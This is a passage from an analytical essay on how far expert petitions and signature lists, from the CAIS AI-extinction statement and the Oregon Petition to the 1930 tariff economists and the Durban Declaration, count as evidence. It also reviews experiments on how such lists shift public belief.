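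The formula comes from averaging estimates. If *n* people estimate a quantity, and each person's error has variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), the error of their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For *m* independent people, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number. This is only a rough guide for petitions, because a signature is a "yes" rather than an estimate.

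About 350 people had signed the CAIS statement at its launch. The table compares a list of that length with one a tenth as long and with the Oregon Petition:

| ρ | 35 signers | 350 signers | 31,487 signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26 | 78 | 99.7 |
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number of opinions can't exceed 1/ρ, however many people sign. If ρ is 0.1, the first 35 signers count as eight independent opinions, the next 315 add fewer than two, and another 31,000 add about a quarter of one. Twenty people with a ρ of 0.02 would count as about 14 independent opinions, more than the entire Oregon list would with a ρ of 0.1.

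These values of ρ are only illustrations, because nobody has measured ρ for any of these lists. To measure it, researchers would have to ask the signers many questions with known answers and see how often they made the same mistakes. They could try this with forecasts about AI that can be checked within a few years, but errors about next year's models may not be correlated in the same way as errors about extinction.

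None of the lists is likely to have a ρ close to zero. Many CAIS signers have read the same arguments, and some work for the same companies. Most of the Steves probably learned about evolution from similar textbooks, though biologists who use the theory in their own research have another chance to notice if it is wrong.

The formula also can't correct for the organiser's choice of whom to include. Even if ρ were zero, a petition could have 350 signers while most of their profession disagreed with them.

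When people sign in public, one after another, their judgements can become highly dependent on each other. Imagine 350 scientists who each have private evidence about a claim. Each person's evidence points the right way two times in three. Each can see who has already signed, and signs if the evidence as a whole favours the claim. If the first two sign on their own evidence, a third scientist whose evidence points the other way will reason that two outweigh one and sign too. So will everyone after that. The list then has 350 names but reflects the evidence of only two people, and its likelihood ratio is 4.

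Economists call this an information cascade. The first CAIS signers were somewhat protected from it because they agreed to sign before the list was public, though the organisers could have told them who else had joined. People who signed the pause letter after its launch could see Bengio, Russell and Musk at the top.

### Does fear keep the Dissent list short?

If signing a petition can damage a career, fewer of the people who agree with it will sign, which lowers the signing rate in the formula for signature counts. Those who sign anyway give better evidence that they mean it. Supporters of the Dissent list claim both effects and can point to some real cases.

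Richard Sternberg, a signer who held an unpaid post at the Smithsonian, also edited a small biology journal. In 2004 he published an article in it by Stephen Meyer that argued for intelligent design, and he later complained that colleagues at the museum had retaliated. The US Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees, wrote in 2005 that its preliminary evidence supported him, but closed the case because he wasn't an employee. In 2007 Iowa State University denied tenure to another signer, the astronomer Guillermo Gonzalez, who had co-written a book arguing that the universe shows signs of design. The university said his research record fell short. E-mails made public later that year showed that colleagues had discussed his support for intelligent design before the decision.

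These cases make the fear understandable, but both men had done much more than sign a two-sentence statement. Sternberg had published Meyer's article and Gonzalez had helped write a book, so their treatment is weak evidence of what happens to someone who only signs. Nobody seems to have compared the later careers of signers with those of similar scientists who didn't sign, and without that comparison, a few well-known disputes can't show how large the risk is for a typical signer.

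The risk also varies from person to person. Retired scientists have no job to lose, and at some religious colleges a biologist probably risks more by endorsing evolution than by doubting it. Doubters were a small minority in Pew's confidential surveys too, so fear may keep some of them from signing, but those people aren't a large share of the profession.

Organisers can let people sign anonymously if they are afraid to give their names. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to protect staff who raise concerns about safety, and six of them signed anonymously. Readers then have to trust the organisers about who the anonymous signers are and what they know.

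### Company heads who warn about their own products

A signature can also benefit the signer. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed the CAIS statement while running companies that sold or were developing the technology it warned about. Fortune (2026) reports that sceptics see such warnings as part of an effort to make AI products "seem all-powerful". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) cites critics, in general terms, who say that Anthropic and OpenAI want to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them as the dominant companies.

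Both articles are about warnings made in 2026, but the same suspicion could apply to the CAIS statement of 2023. Two weeks before it appeared, Altman asked a US Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models, and a large company can afford a licence more easily than a small competitor can.

Commercial interests can influence even careful experts. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. This difference could arise without any lying if researchers interpreted unclear results generously, or if companies paid mainly for studies of drugs that already looked promising.

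The opposite argument is that companies rarely announce that their own product might kill everyone. Such a warning could frighten customers and encourage strict laws, so executives would have a reason not to give one they didn't believe. American courts reason similarly when they admit some second-hand statements that went against the speaker's own interest, because the speaker was unlikely to make them without believing them.

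The choice between these views depends on how likely an executive would have been to sign if he thought the risk was negligible. The CAIS statement committed him to no particular action and put his name beside those of the field's most respected scientists, so a cynical executive could easily have signed it. The pause letter would have been harder for him to sign, and none of the three signed it. Their CAIS signatures are therefore weak evidence of what they believed.

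There is better evidence of Altman's beliefs. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI announced its existence, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He had no AI model to advertise then, so he is unlikely to have invented the fear to sell one. He could still have held the belief sincerely and later found it useful.

The commercial argument also applies to only some of the signers. Without anyone who worked for an AI company, the list would still include Bengio and Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely. Academics can have interests too, and Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract funding. People who study AI safety benefit when governments and donors take extinction seriously. An outsider would find it hard to tell how much this interest affects their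 judgement. It would also raise ρ, because it would push many of them in the same direction.

### A costly warning in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), he wrote that he had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He added that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Coxon thought Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence first because it believed itself to be the only responsible laboratory.

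Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees have to stay for six before they own their shares. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had given up all his equity by leaving early. A CAIS signer, by contrast, only had to fill in a form and answer an e-mail.

The likelihood ratio shows why it matters what a person gives up to issue a warning. Suppose half of the executives who feared AI would have signed the CAIS statement, along with a quarter of those who didn't. A signature would then only double the odds that an executive was sincere. If one worried researcher in 100 would give up shares to issue a public warning, but only one unworried researcher in 10,000 would, Coxon's resignation would multiply the odds of sincerity by 100. These figures are invented, but the second ratio is surely larger than the first.

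Coxon's sacrifice was limited. He kept a financial interest in the industry through his OpenAI shares, and he gained worldwide attention. But he also criticised OpenAI, which is hard to explain as an attempt to raise the value of those shares. A commentary in Fortune (2026) praised him for giving up the Anthropic stock but argued that his message was less valuable than it could have been.

His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, but people can make large sacrifices for false beliefs. He also did not reveal a specific failure that outsiders could investigate. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. His warning was mainly a judgement about the future, based on several years of working with these systems.

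In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares the more than 100 million views of Coxon's posts with the views of earlier warnings: 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI over safety in 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Lichtenberg points out that a larger audience doesn't make Coxon's claim more credible than theirs. Repetition can make a claim seem more plausible whether or not it is true.

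Several researchers soon supported Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know how likely literal extinction was, but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

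These statements strongly support Coxon's claim that people who build AI are afraid of it, because the researchers were describing their own beliefs and those of their colleagues. They add less to the case that AI will cause extinction. Most of the researchers worked for the same company, and they had probably seen much of the same evidence and discussed it with one another. Colleagues who disagreed with Coxon could have said nothing.

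Barnett's test of predictability helps separate the stronger statements from the weaker ones. Hubinger's job is to study how AI systems could go wrong, so it was predictable that he would take the danger seriously. Paul Christiano has also worked on AI safety for years, so his concern was predictable too. But he was known for expecting AI to develop fairly gradually, so his warning that people might lose control in the very near term, which Semafor reported that week, was harder to predict and therefore adds more.

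Agreeing with Coxon also required less sacrifice than resigning. Saying publicly that your employer has no plan for controlling its technology carries some risk, though probably less at Anthropic, which Axios describes as traditionally more open about safety concerns than its rivals. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still do so when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Nobody was offering Thomas that exchange, so he gave up nothing by making the promise, and keeping his shares wouldn't prove that he was insincere.

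## Do such lists change what the public believes?

Most people who read a petition know little about how the organisers recruited the signers, so a list can persuade them even if it is weak evidence. Several teams of psychologists have tested this by showing the Oregon Petition to members of the public. Their main question is usually what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. The researchers take the correct answer to be about 97 per cent, and most people guess lower.

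### Nine points from one petition

*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2017) surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to find which of six common claims by opponents of climate action was the most influential. Respondents found the claim that scientists have reached no consensus both the most familiar and the most convincing. The researchers had based that claim on the Oregon Petition, so in their main experiment they used a copy of the petition with anything that identified its source removed.

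The researchers recruited 2,167 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant estimated the level of scientific agreement, read one of five sets of messages or solved a word puzzle, and then estimated it again. One message was a pie chart with the statement that 97 per cent of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Some participants also read a warning about misleading tactics before they saw the petition.

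| What participants saw | Estimate before | Estimate after | Change | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzle | 72.2% | 72.5% | +0.4 | – |
| Pie chart | 70.6% | 90.3% | +19.7 | 1.23 |
| Petition | 72.0% | 63.1% | −9.0 | 0.48 |
| Pie chart, then petition | 73.5% | 73.0% | −0.5 | 0.04 |
| Pie chart, short warning, then petition | 73.3% | 79.8% | +6.5 | 0.33 |
| Pie chart, short and detailed warnings, then petition | 71.2% | 83.9% | +12.7 | 0.75 |

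The last column gives the size of the difference from the word-puzzle group in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The petition cancelled the whole effect of the pie chart. It caused a drop of about 20 points among people who had just seen the chart, but only nine among those who hadn't. Perhaps a belief formed a minute ago is easier to undo than one held for years.

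The pie chart's effect partly reflects memory, because participants could repeat the number they had just read. The petition gave no percentage, so the people who lowered their estimates after reading it must have inferred how many scientists disagree.

### Smaller changes in beliefs about the climate

Someone can lower their estimate of scientific agreement without changing their own view of the climate. The 2017 team reported little effect on participants' other beliefs, apart from their support for public action. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalyzed the same data, comparing only participants who saw the petition alone with those who solved the puzzle.

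According to a reanalysis, the petition lowered all five beliefs and attitudes measured, though four of the changes were small. On a five-point scale of belief that climate change is happening, people who read the petition averaged 4.20 and the others 4.32. On a seven-point scale of support for action, the averages were 5.24 and 5.44. The original team had compared all six groups at once, which may have hidden such small differences.

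### Different results in other samples

Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, showed text from the petition's website to about half of 392 Americans. They asked each person to estimate scientific agreement only once, at the end, so nobody could change an earlier answer to please the researchers. Among people who had received no warning, the average estimate was 44.5 per cent for those who read the text and 54.5 per cent for those who didn't.

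Cook and colleagues report that the petition's average effect was not statistically significant, but their test combined people who had received a warning with people who hadn't. For those without a warning, the published averages and standard deviations give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 18 points. The petition therefore probably lowered that group's estimates, though the sample was too small to measure the drop precisely.

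The two American teams disagree about whom the petition affects. Cook and colleagues found that reading it made strong supporters of free markets more doubtful about human-caused warming and made people with little enthusiasm for free markets more convinced. In the larger experiment, the petition on its own lowered the estimates of Democrats, Independents and Republicans by about the same amount, between 8.5 and 9.1 points. Party and support for free markets aren't the same, but they overlap enough that one would expect some difference between the parties if Cook's result were general.

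Schmid-Petri and Bürger (2022), in *The effect of misinformation and inoculation*, repeated Cook's experiment with 629 people in Germany. Their text linked the Oregon Petition to the Leipzig Declaration, a similar list begun at a conference there in 1995. The text had hardly any effect. They point out that fewer Germans doubt climate change, that 63 per cent of participants had a university degree, and that their text mentioned fewer signers than Cook's.

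In the most recent of these experiments, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues showed the petition to 302 Americans who had received no warning (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, 2025). The participants' estimates fell by 4.8 points (*d* = 0.24), about half as much as in 2017.

| Experiment | Country | Estimate without the petition | Estimate after it | Difference |
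|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | US | 54.5% | 44.5% | −10.0 |
| van der Linden and colleagues | US | 72.0% | 63.1% | −9.0 |
| Schmid-Petri and Bürger | Germany | 77.5% | 75.0% | −2.5 |
| Maertens and colleagues (2025) | US | 84.3% | 79.5% | −4.8 |

The petition had less effect on groups that already thought scientists largely agreed. Four results are too few to establish a pattern, but this one is plausible because people confident that a consensus exists have more reason to dismiss a list presented as evidence against it.

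In all four experiments, the researchers measured the petition's effect soon after people read it, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts.

### What do readers infer from 31,000 names?

The usual explanation is that people have no time to study the climate, so they rely on what they think the experts believe. A petition with 31,000 names suggests that the experts are divided. When people lower their estimate of expert agreement, they become less convinced of climate change and less worried about it, which in turn reduces their support for action. Psychologists call this sequence the gateway belief model.

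This inference only makes sense if the reader ignores how many people were eligible to sign. Before reading the petition, participants in the 2017 experiment thought that about 28 per cent of climate scientists did not accept human-caused climate change. If 28 per cent of the 10.6 million eligible graduates also did not accept it, about three million people might have signed, and 31,000 signatures would be no surprise. But after reading the petition, the participants raised their estimate of dissent to 37 per cent. Presumably 31,000 sounded like a lot, and they had no number in the petition to compare it with.

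The reanalysis by Logemann and colleagues gives the gateway model only partial support. In the 2017 data, about a third of the petition's effect on support for action passed through the other beliefs measured. The rest was a direct effect that the model doesn't explain. People whose estimate of scientific agreement fell tended to lose some support for action, but they were not significantly more likely to become less worried or to doubt that climate change was happening. The researchers measured all these changes at the same time, so they can't show that the estimate of agreement changed first.

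None of these experiments isolates the effect of the signatures. The petition also states that there is "no convincing scientific evidence" of catastrophic warming, and Cook's text argued outright that scientists had reached no consensus. Some participants may have believed these statements regardless of how many people had signed. The German team's remark about fewer signers suggests that numbers matter, but their experiment differed from Cook's in too many other ways to test this.

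Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving all participants the same text and randomly varying the number of signers from none to 300 to 31,000. Another group could see the largest number and also be told that the signers were about one in 337 of those eligible. If the usual explanation is right, participants' estimates of expert agreement should fall as the list grows, and the extra fact should reverse most of that drop.

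### Warning people in advance

Psychologists call a warning of this kind an inoculation because it exposes people to a weakened version of a misleading argument before they meet the real one. In the short warning, van der Linden and colleagues told people that "politically motivated groups use misleading tactics" to suggest that scientists disagree, and repeated that scientists hardly disagree at all, but did not teach any of the four tests.

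Participants given the detailed warning were told that some of the petition's signatures were fraudulent, including those of Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1 per cent of the signers had a background in climate or atmospheric science. The point about expertise is good, because climatologists and atmospheric scientists make up about 0.5 per cent of the list by the petition's own breakdown. The point about false names is much weaker, because a few pranks hardly affect a list of 31,000. We can't tell from the experiment which of these arguments persuaded people.

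People who received both warnings kept about two-thirds of the pie chart's effect, and those who received only the short one kept a third. But every group that received a warning also saw the pie chart, and the short warning repeated the chart's message, so some of the benefit may have come from hearing about the consensus twice.

Williams and Bond (2020), in *Inoculating the public against misinformation about climate change: A replication study*, repeated the experiment with 792 people after publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan. They confirmed that information about the consensus raises estimates of agreement, and that estimates also rose among people who were warned before seeing the misinformation. But they could not confirm that the warning protected people any better than the consensus information alone. This failure to replicate is serious because that comparison is the main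 evidence that the warning adds anything.

Cook and colleagues warned people only about irrelevant expertise, without mentioning the petition. Their warning showed an old cigarette advertisement, "20,679 Physicians say 'Luckies are less irritating'", and explained how companies use people who seem to be experts but have no relevant knowledge. Among people who had read this warning, the petition no longer lowered estimates of agreement. Those who read the petition estimated 51.6 per cent agreement, and those who didn't estimated 50.4 per cent.

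Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, adapted this warning for a much larger experiment with 3,007 Americans. They added a passage about genetically modified food and had each participant read either a version of the Oregon Petition or a similar petition against such food. Asked which of four climate headlines they wanted to read, 73 per cent of those who had read the warning picked an accurate one, compared with 64 per cent of the others.

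The warning did much less for people who then read the petition. The petition lowered the accuracy of their climate beliefs by 0.087 points on a four-point scale without a warning and by 0.054 with one. The difference of 0.033 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.10, so the warning might have given no protection or might have cancelled the petition's effect completely. The petition's effect was so small that even 3,007 people were too few to tell.

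Studies of warnings against other climate messages conflict too. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested six kinds of warning against 20 misleading statements and found no clear evidence that the warnings protected people's feelings about climate action. But according to ScienceUpFirst's summary of *a registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most cited climate messages*, the most successful messages among 13,000 Americans combined the scientific consensus with a warning about fake debates. These messages changed people's beliefs but not their donations to environmental causes.

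### How soon do people forget a warning?

*Combatting climate change misinformation* (Maertens, Anseel and van der Linden, 2020) reports an experiment with a week between the warning and the petition, which found no significant loss of protection. Maertens and colleagues used longer delays in 2025, with a final sample of 1,825 people. Some read a page combining the 97 per cent message with a warning, and everyone read the petition just before giving their final estimate.

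When the petition followed immediately, people who had read the warning page gave much higher estimates than people who hadn't (*d* = 0.74). The difference shrank to 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. Among people who reread the page after about eight days, it was 0.48 at 29 days. Rereading improved people's memory of the page but not their motivation to resist misinformation, which suggests that protection fades mainly because people forget.

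The month-long results are less certain than the others because nearly half the people in those groups dropped out. The team also showed the consensus message and the warning together, so the results can't separate how long people remember the warning from how long they remember the number 97.

### Doubting an accurate list

A warning about misleading lists can also lower people's trust in accurate claims. One of the headlines used by Chun and colleagues said that 90 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine considered genetically modified food safe. Participants who had read the warning rated this accurate headline 0.05 points lower for accuracy on a four-point scale than those who had not, and were less interested in reading it. The warning had no such effect on a headline about 92 per cent of biomedical scientists.

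The researchers suggest that the laureates looked to some participants like another group of fake experts. That suspicion was partly reasonable, because a physicist with a Nobel Prize may know very little about crops. But a signatory's lack of relevant expertise is a reason to give the signature less weight, and some participants seem to have treated it as a reason to doubt the claim itself.

The CAIS statement could provoke the same reaction, since it also relies on eminent names and many of its signers work outside AI. But none of the experiments above tested it, and their results may not apply. The Oregon Petition's organisers stressed a large number of signatures to cast doubt on a danger, while the Center for AI Safety used a few hundred well-known people to draw attention to one. Readers who trust Hinton might be persuaded by his name alone, whatever the length of the list.

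To find out whether the signatures on the Center for AI Safety's statement change what people believe, researchers would have to show everyone the statement, show the names to a random half, and compare the two groups' answers. A poll that only asked people whether they agreed with the statement would not be enough, because they might agree with it whoever had signed. Comparing public opinion before and after the statement's release on 30 May 2023 would not be enough either, because people were also hearing about AI from the news and using ChatGPT themselves.

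## Would these tests have picked out the lists that proved right?

Nobody can yet say whether the CAIS signers were right, but later evidence has largely settled the claims in several older petitions by credentialed signatories. Applying the four tests to those petitions gives a rough check of how well the tests work, provided they use only what readers could have known when each list appeared.

### A thousand economists against a tariff

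In the spring of 1930 the US Congress was close to passing the Smoot-Hawley tariff bill, which would raise import duties on 890 kinds of goods. On 5 May The New York Times printed a front-page statement by 1,028 economists who opposed the bill. *American Tariff*, a news cable of the same day, describes them as members of the American Economic Association from 179 colleges in 46 states, and says they wanted President Herbert Hoover to veto the bill if Congress passed it. The Harvard Crimson credited Frank Taussig, a Harvard economist and leading authority on tariffs, with starting the petition.

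The names are easy to check because the Congressional Record printed all of them, and *Economists Against Smoot-Hawley* reprints the list with two accounts of the protest. Readers commenting on History News Network's *Economists versus Smoot Hawley* (2007) searched the list and noticed that two famous Chicago economists, Jacob Viner and Frank Knight, were missing. They could not tell whether either man had refused to sign.

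The base population was small, at most a few thousand Association members. Even if there were 5,000, about a fifth of them signed, whereas only 0.3 per cent of those eligible signed the Oregon Petition.

The signers made specific forecasts, which the National Taxpayers Union's *NTU Tariffs Letter Signature Form* (2018) reproduces in shortened form. They predicted that consumers would pay higher prices, that farmers would pay more for manufactured goods and sell less abroad, and that other countries would "pay us back in kind" with duties on American exports.

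Readers in 1930 could already partly check the last forecast. *The Hawley-Smoot Tariff and the Great Depression, 1928–1932* (Irwin, 2017) reports that 23 countries had filed 59 protests against the bill by September 1929. Republican leaders dismissed talk of retaliation as hypothetical.

Senator Reed Smoot, one of the bill's sponsors, had also questioned whether economists knew the field. When three economists at the University of Wisconsin calculated what the sugar duty cost the public, he replied that they had "not the slightest practical knowledge" of the matter and that he preferred the evidence of "practical sugar men". The sugar producers knew their industry, but they also stood to gain from the duty.

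Hoover signed the bill in June, and several countries retaliated. Canada raised its duty on eggs from 3 to 10 cents a dozen to match the new American rate. American egg exports to Canada fell from about 920,000 dozen in 1929 to fewer than 14,000 dozen in 1932. Irwin cites an estimate that Canada's higher tariffs cut total American exports to Canada by 21 per cent. O'Brien, an economist at Lehigh University, thinks that early accounts exaggerated the retaliation and that Britain's turn to tariffs in 1931 owed little to the American law, but he considers the case of Canada fairly clear.

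The forecast about prices is harder to judge, because the Great Depression caused wholesale prices to fall by 37 per cent between August 1929 and March 1933. The economists had meant that the tariff would make prices higher than they would have been without it, and it almost certainly did for the goods it covered.

The 1930 economists now get credit for more than they predicted. The National Taxpayers Union wrote that Congress had ignored their advice and that Americans "paid the price". Most economists reject the popular belief that the tariff caused the Depression or made it much worse. The law raised the average duty on taxed imports from about 40 to 46 per cent, and those imports came to only 1.4 per cent of the American economy. The signers had not forecast a depression, and they were right about most of what they did say.

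### A book with a hundred names

In 1931 Hans Israel, Erich Ruckhaber and Rudolf Weinmann published *A Hundred Authors Against Einstein* in Leipzig. According to Weekly Science Quiz (2013), 28 of the hundred wrote short essays, the editors took excerpts from the published work of another 19, and the remaining 53 appear only in a list of opponents. The editors could have compiled that list without asking anyone on it, so readers had only the editors' word that those 53 people opposed Einstein.

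Few of the contributors were research physicists, and many were philosophers. The editors required only that contributors oppose relativity, so the book had no countable base population. It also had no common text; each essayist attacked the theory for his own reasons, and two of them could contradict each other and both stay in the book.

A German reader in 1931 could also read what better-informed people thought of the essays. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who had studied relativity with Einstein, called them "a magnificent collection of naive errors" in a review reprinted in Reichenbach and Cohen (1978). Von Brunn's *Review of "100 authors against Einstein"* (1931) was kinder about the public's doubts, which he blamed on overzealous and badly informed supporters of relativity.

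The book's defenders could have replied that physicists were simply defending one another. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, many of Einstein's opponents came to believe that a conspiracy explained their lack of influence. A reader could not rule out a conspiracy by counting names, but the essays were in print, so a reader could check their mistakes without having to trust whoever pointed them out.

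During the eclipses of 1919 and 1922, astronomers had already measured the bending of starlight that Einstein's general theory predicted. *100 Authors against Einstein* (2020) describes two of the many later confirmations: the detection of gravitational waves, announced in 2016, and the slow rotation of a star's orbit around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, reported in 2020. Einstein is supposed to have said of the book that one author would have been enough if he were wrong.

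### The 364 and the budget of 1981

In March 1981 Britain's Conservative government raised taxes by about £4 billion, or 2 per cent of national income, during a recession. It was following monetarism, the theory that governments can control inflation through the money supply, and that unemployment will then fall by itself. Two Cambridge economists, Frank Hahn and Robert Neild, began drafting a letter of protest to The Times. In *The 1981 statement by 364 economists*, Neild recalls that they turned the letter into a statement because more colleagues wanted to sign it than the newspaper could have listed.

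Hahn and Neild sent the statement to one senior economist at each British university and asked each to show it to colleagues. In their covering letter, they said it was "cast in terms which we hope will command wide agreement" (Hahn and Neild, 1981). Within about two weeks they had 364 names from 36 universities, according to the New Zealand newspaper The Press (1981).

This list does very well on three of the tests. The signers were current or retired members of university economics departments, so colleagues could confirm their names and a diligent reader could have counted the people eligible to sign. Their expertise was also relevant. *It was bold, it was brutal, but who was proved right in 1981?* reports that they included most of the government's former chief economic advisers, as well as Amartya Sen, who later won a Nobel prize, and Mervyn King, who later ran the Bank of England.

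The signers also seem to have spoken for most of their profession. The essay *Did the 1981 Budget refute naïve Keynesianism?* calls their forecasts "quite wrong" but accepts that the overwhelming majority of British academic economists disapproved of the budget, a concession Robinson's critics never had to make.

Yet people still argue about whether the 364 were right. They wrote that there was no basis in economic theory for the government's belief in an automatic recovery, that "present policies will deepen the depression", and that the damage would threaten social and political stability. They added that better policies existed but did not name them.

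| | About the time of the budget | By 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 10% (1981) | 12% |
| Inflation | 18% (1980 peak) | 5% |
| National output | Falling | Growing |

*Can 364 economists all be wrong?*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, points out that the economy began to grow almost immediately after the budget. But Stephen Nickell, one of the signers, says in a passage quoted in *How Maggie beat the experts* that the 364 were "perfectly correct to complain" because unemployment rose for several years. He adds that inflation would also have come down under a gentler policy.

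The signers did not say whether they were measuring the depression by output or by jobs, or when it would deepen. Their forecast failed within months if they meant output, but was right for three years if they meant jobs. The forecast of unrest is just as hard to judge. Riots broke out in Brixton in April 1981 and in Toxteth in July, but Hahn himself said later that the "tolerance of the British working class" had prevented the strife he feared.

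Neild has conceded more than most. He still thinks the statements about economic theory were correct, but he admits that the depression "did not deepen as much as we had predicted". He also came to believe that Britain had needed a short, hard dose of deflation to stop prices spiralling, and that he and most other economists had shied away from it. He suggests that the two sides might treat the dispute over forecasts as a draw.

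### Two lists about the cause of AIDS

By 2000 nearly all specialists agreed that HIV causes AIDS. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, was not convinced, and had consulted Peter Duesberg, an American virologist who denied it. Before an international AIDS conference opened in Durban that July, a committee of scientists drafted the Durban Declaration and published it in *Nature*. The Austin Chronicle's *About AIDS* (2000) reports more than 5,000 signatories, including 11 Nobel laureates.

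*Genesis of the Durban Declaration* (2000) contains the recruitment e-mail. On 22 June Simon Wain-Hobson, writing for a committee of 181 people in 43 countries, asked recipients to reply by 27 June with their name, main degree, title and institution, and to pass the request on. He told them not to ask students, since the organisers wanted only people with "major university qualifications". The organisers also asked scientists employed by companies not to sign, which made it harder to accuse the signers of protecting drug sales.

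Robinson could have written parts of this e-mail. Wain-Hobson wrote that "many of you will say that HIV/AIDS is not your area", and assured them that they had heard enough of the arguments over the years to understand the link. "The more the better," he added. Millions of people around the world met the degree rule, so 5,000 signatures are almost no evidence of how common the view was among them. An e-mailed reply is also weak verification, especially with five days to collect thousands.

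The declaration had better evidence of expertise than the number of signatures suggests. *The Durban Declaration Organising Committee* (2000) lists the committee members' posts, including director of HIV prevention and vaccine research at South Africa's Medical Research Council. Jerry Coovadia, who helped to convene the conference, told Health-e News (*Scientists re-affrim assertion that HIV causes AIDS*, 2000) that 160 scientists in South Africa had signed, most of the people in the country who worked on the disease. If he was right, those 160 signatures support a claim about how common the view was among specialists, which the other 5,000 cannot do.

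The text also made many claims that a doctor could check. People who received blood containing HIV developed AIDS, and people who received screened blood did not. Drugs that stopped the virus from multiplying in a test tube also delayed the illness in patients. Where patients could get treatment, deaths from AIDS had fallen by more than 80 per cent.

The doubters had started their own list in 1991 as the Group for the Scientific Reappraisal of the HIV/AIDS Hypothesis, and it eventually grew to more than 2,000 names. The signers included Duesberg, an expert on the family of viruses to which HIV belongs, and Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry for a method of copying DNA. Others had much less relevant training. Phillip Johnson, for example, was a law professor who helped found the intelligent design movement.

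In their text, the doubters said that many scientists now questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and asked for an independent group to reappraise the evidence. They did not name another cause. Like the Discovery Institute's call for "careful examination", this request could never turn out to be false.

Some doubters attacked the declaration directly. *The Durban Declaration is not accepted by all* (2000) appeared as a letter in *Nature* that September, and Roulette, in *The Durban Declaration*, complained that the signers had named HIV as the sole cause of AIDS "without proof". But the signers had listed their evidence, and critics needed to explain why recipients of screened blood stayed well.

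The evidence that HIV causes AIDS was already overwhelming in 2000 and has since become stronger. People with HIV who start treatment early can now expect to live nearly as long as people without it. The signers had warned that denying the evidence would lead to countless deaths. In 2008, researchers at Harvard estimated that more than 330,000 people had died in South Africa between 2000 and 2005 because Mbeki's government was slow to provide antiretroviral drugs.

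### How COVID-19 spreads

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on Twitter that "COVID19 is NOT airborne". It believed the virus travelled mainly in droplets that fell to the ground within a metre or two, and on hands and surfaces. Lidia Morawska, a physicist in Brisbane who studies airborne particles, had already organised 36 specialists to press the WHO to reconsider. On 6 July she and Donald Milton, who studies how respiratory viruses spread, published an appeal in *Clinical Infectious Diseases* with the support of 239 scientists.

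The journal published the supporters' names and institutions, so they were easy to verify. Nobody could count the base population, because the appeal had no formal rule about who could join.

Field relevance was the difficult test, because a reader who assumed that doctors were the experts on a disease would have sided with the WHO. Part of the dispute was about how long a droplet stays in the air, which is a question of physics. Many of the 239 were engineers, chemists and physicists who worked on aerosols, while the WHO's advisers knew more about preventing infection in hospitals. Medical guidance often treated any particle larger than 5 micrometres as one that would soon fall, but aerosol scientists knew that much larger particles could float across a room.

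The text helped with this choice because the signers gave reasons a reader could follow. They claimed only a significant potential for inhaling the virus at distances of up to several metres. One example was a restaurant in Guangzhou where three families at neighbouring tables caught the virus, although video showed no contact between them. The signers asked for better ventilation and less crowding indoors.

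A group of hospital specialists replied in the same journal that the disease was spreading as expected from droplets and close contact. So in July 2020, a careful reader could reasonably have accepted that some of the spread was probably airborne but remained unsure how much.

Three days after the appeal, the WHO said it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded and poorly ventilated rooms. That August, researchers in Florida reported recovering live virus from hospital air as far as 4.8 metres from patients. In 2021, the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention acknowledged that people could catch the virus by breathing air that carried it across a room.

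### The lists side by side

| List | Verification | Field relevance | Wording | Base population | Later evidence |
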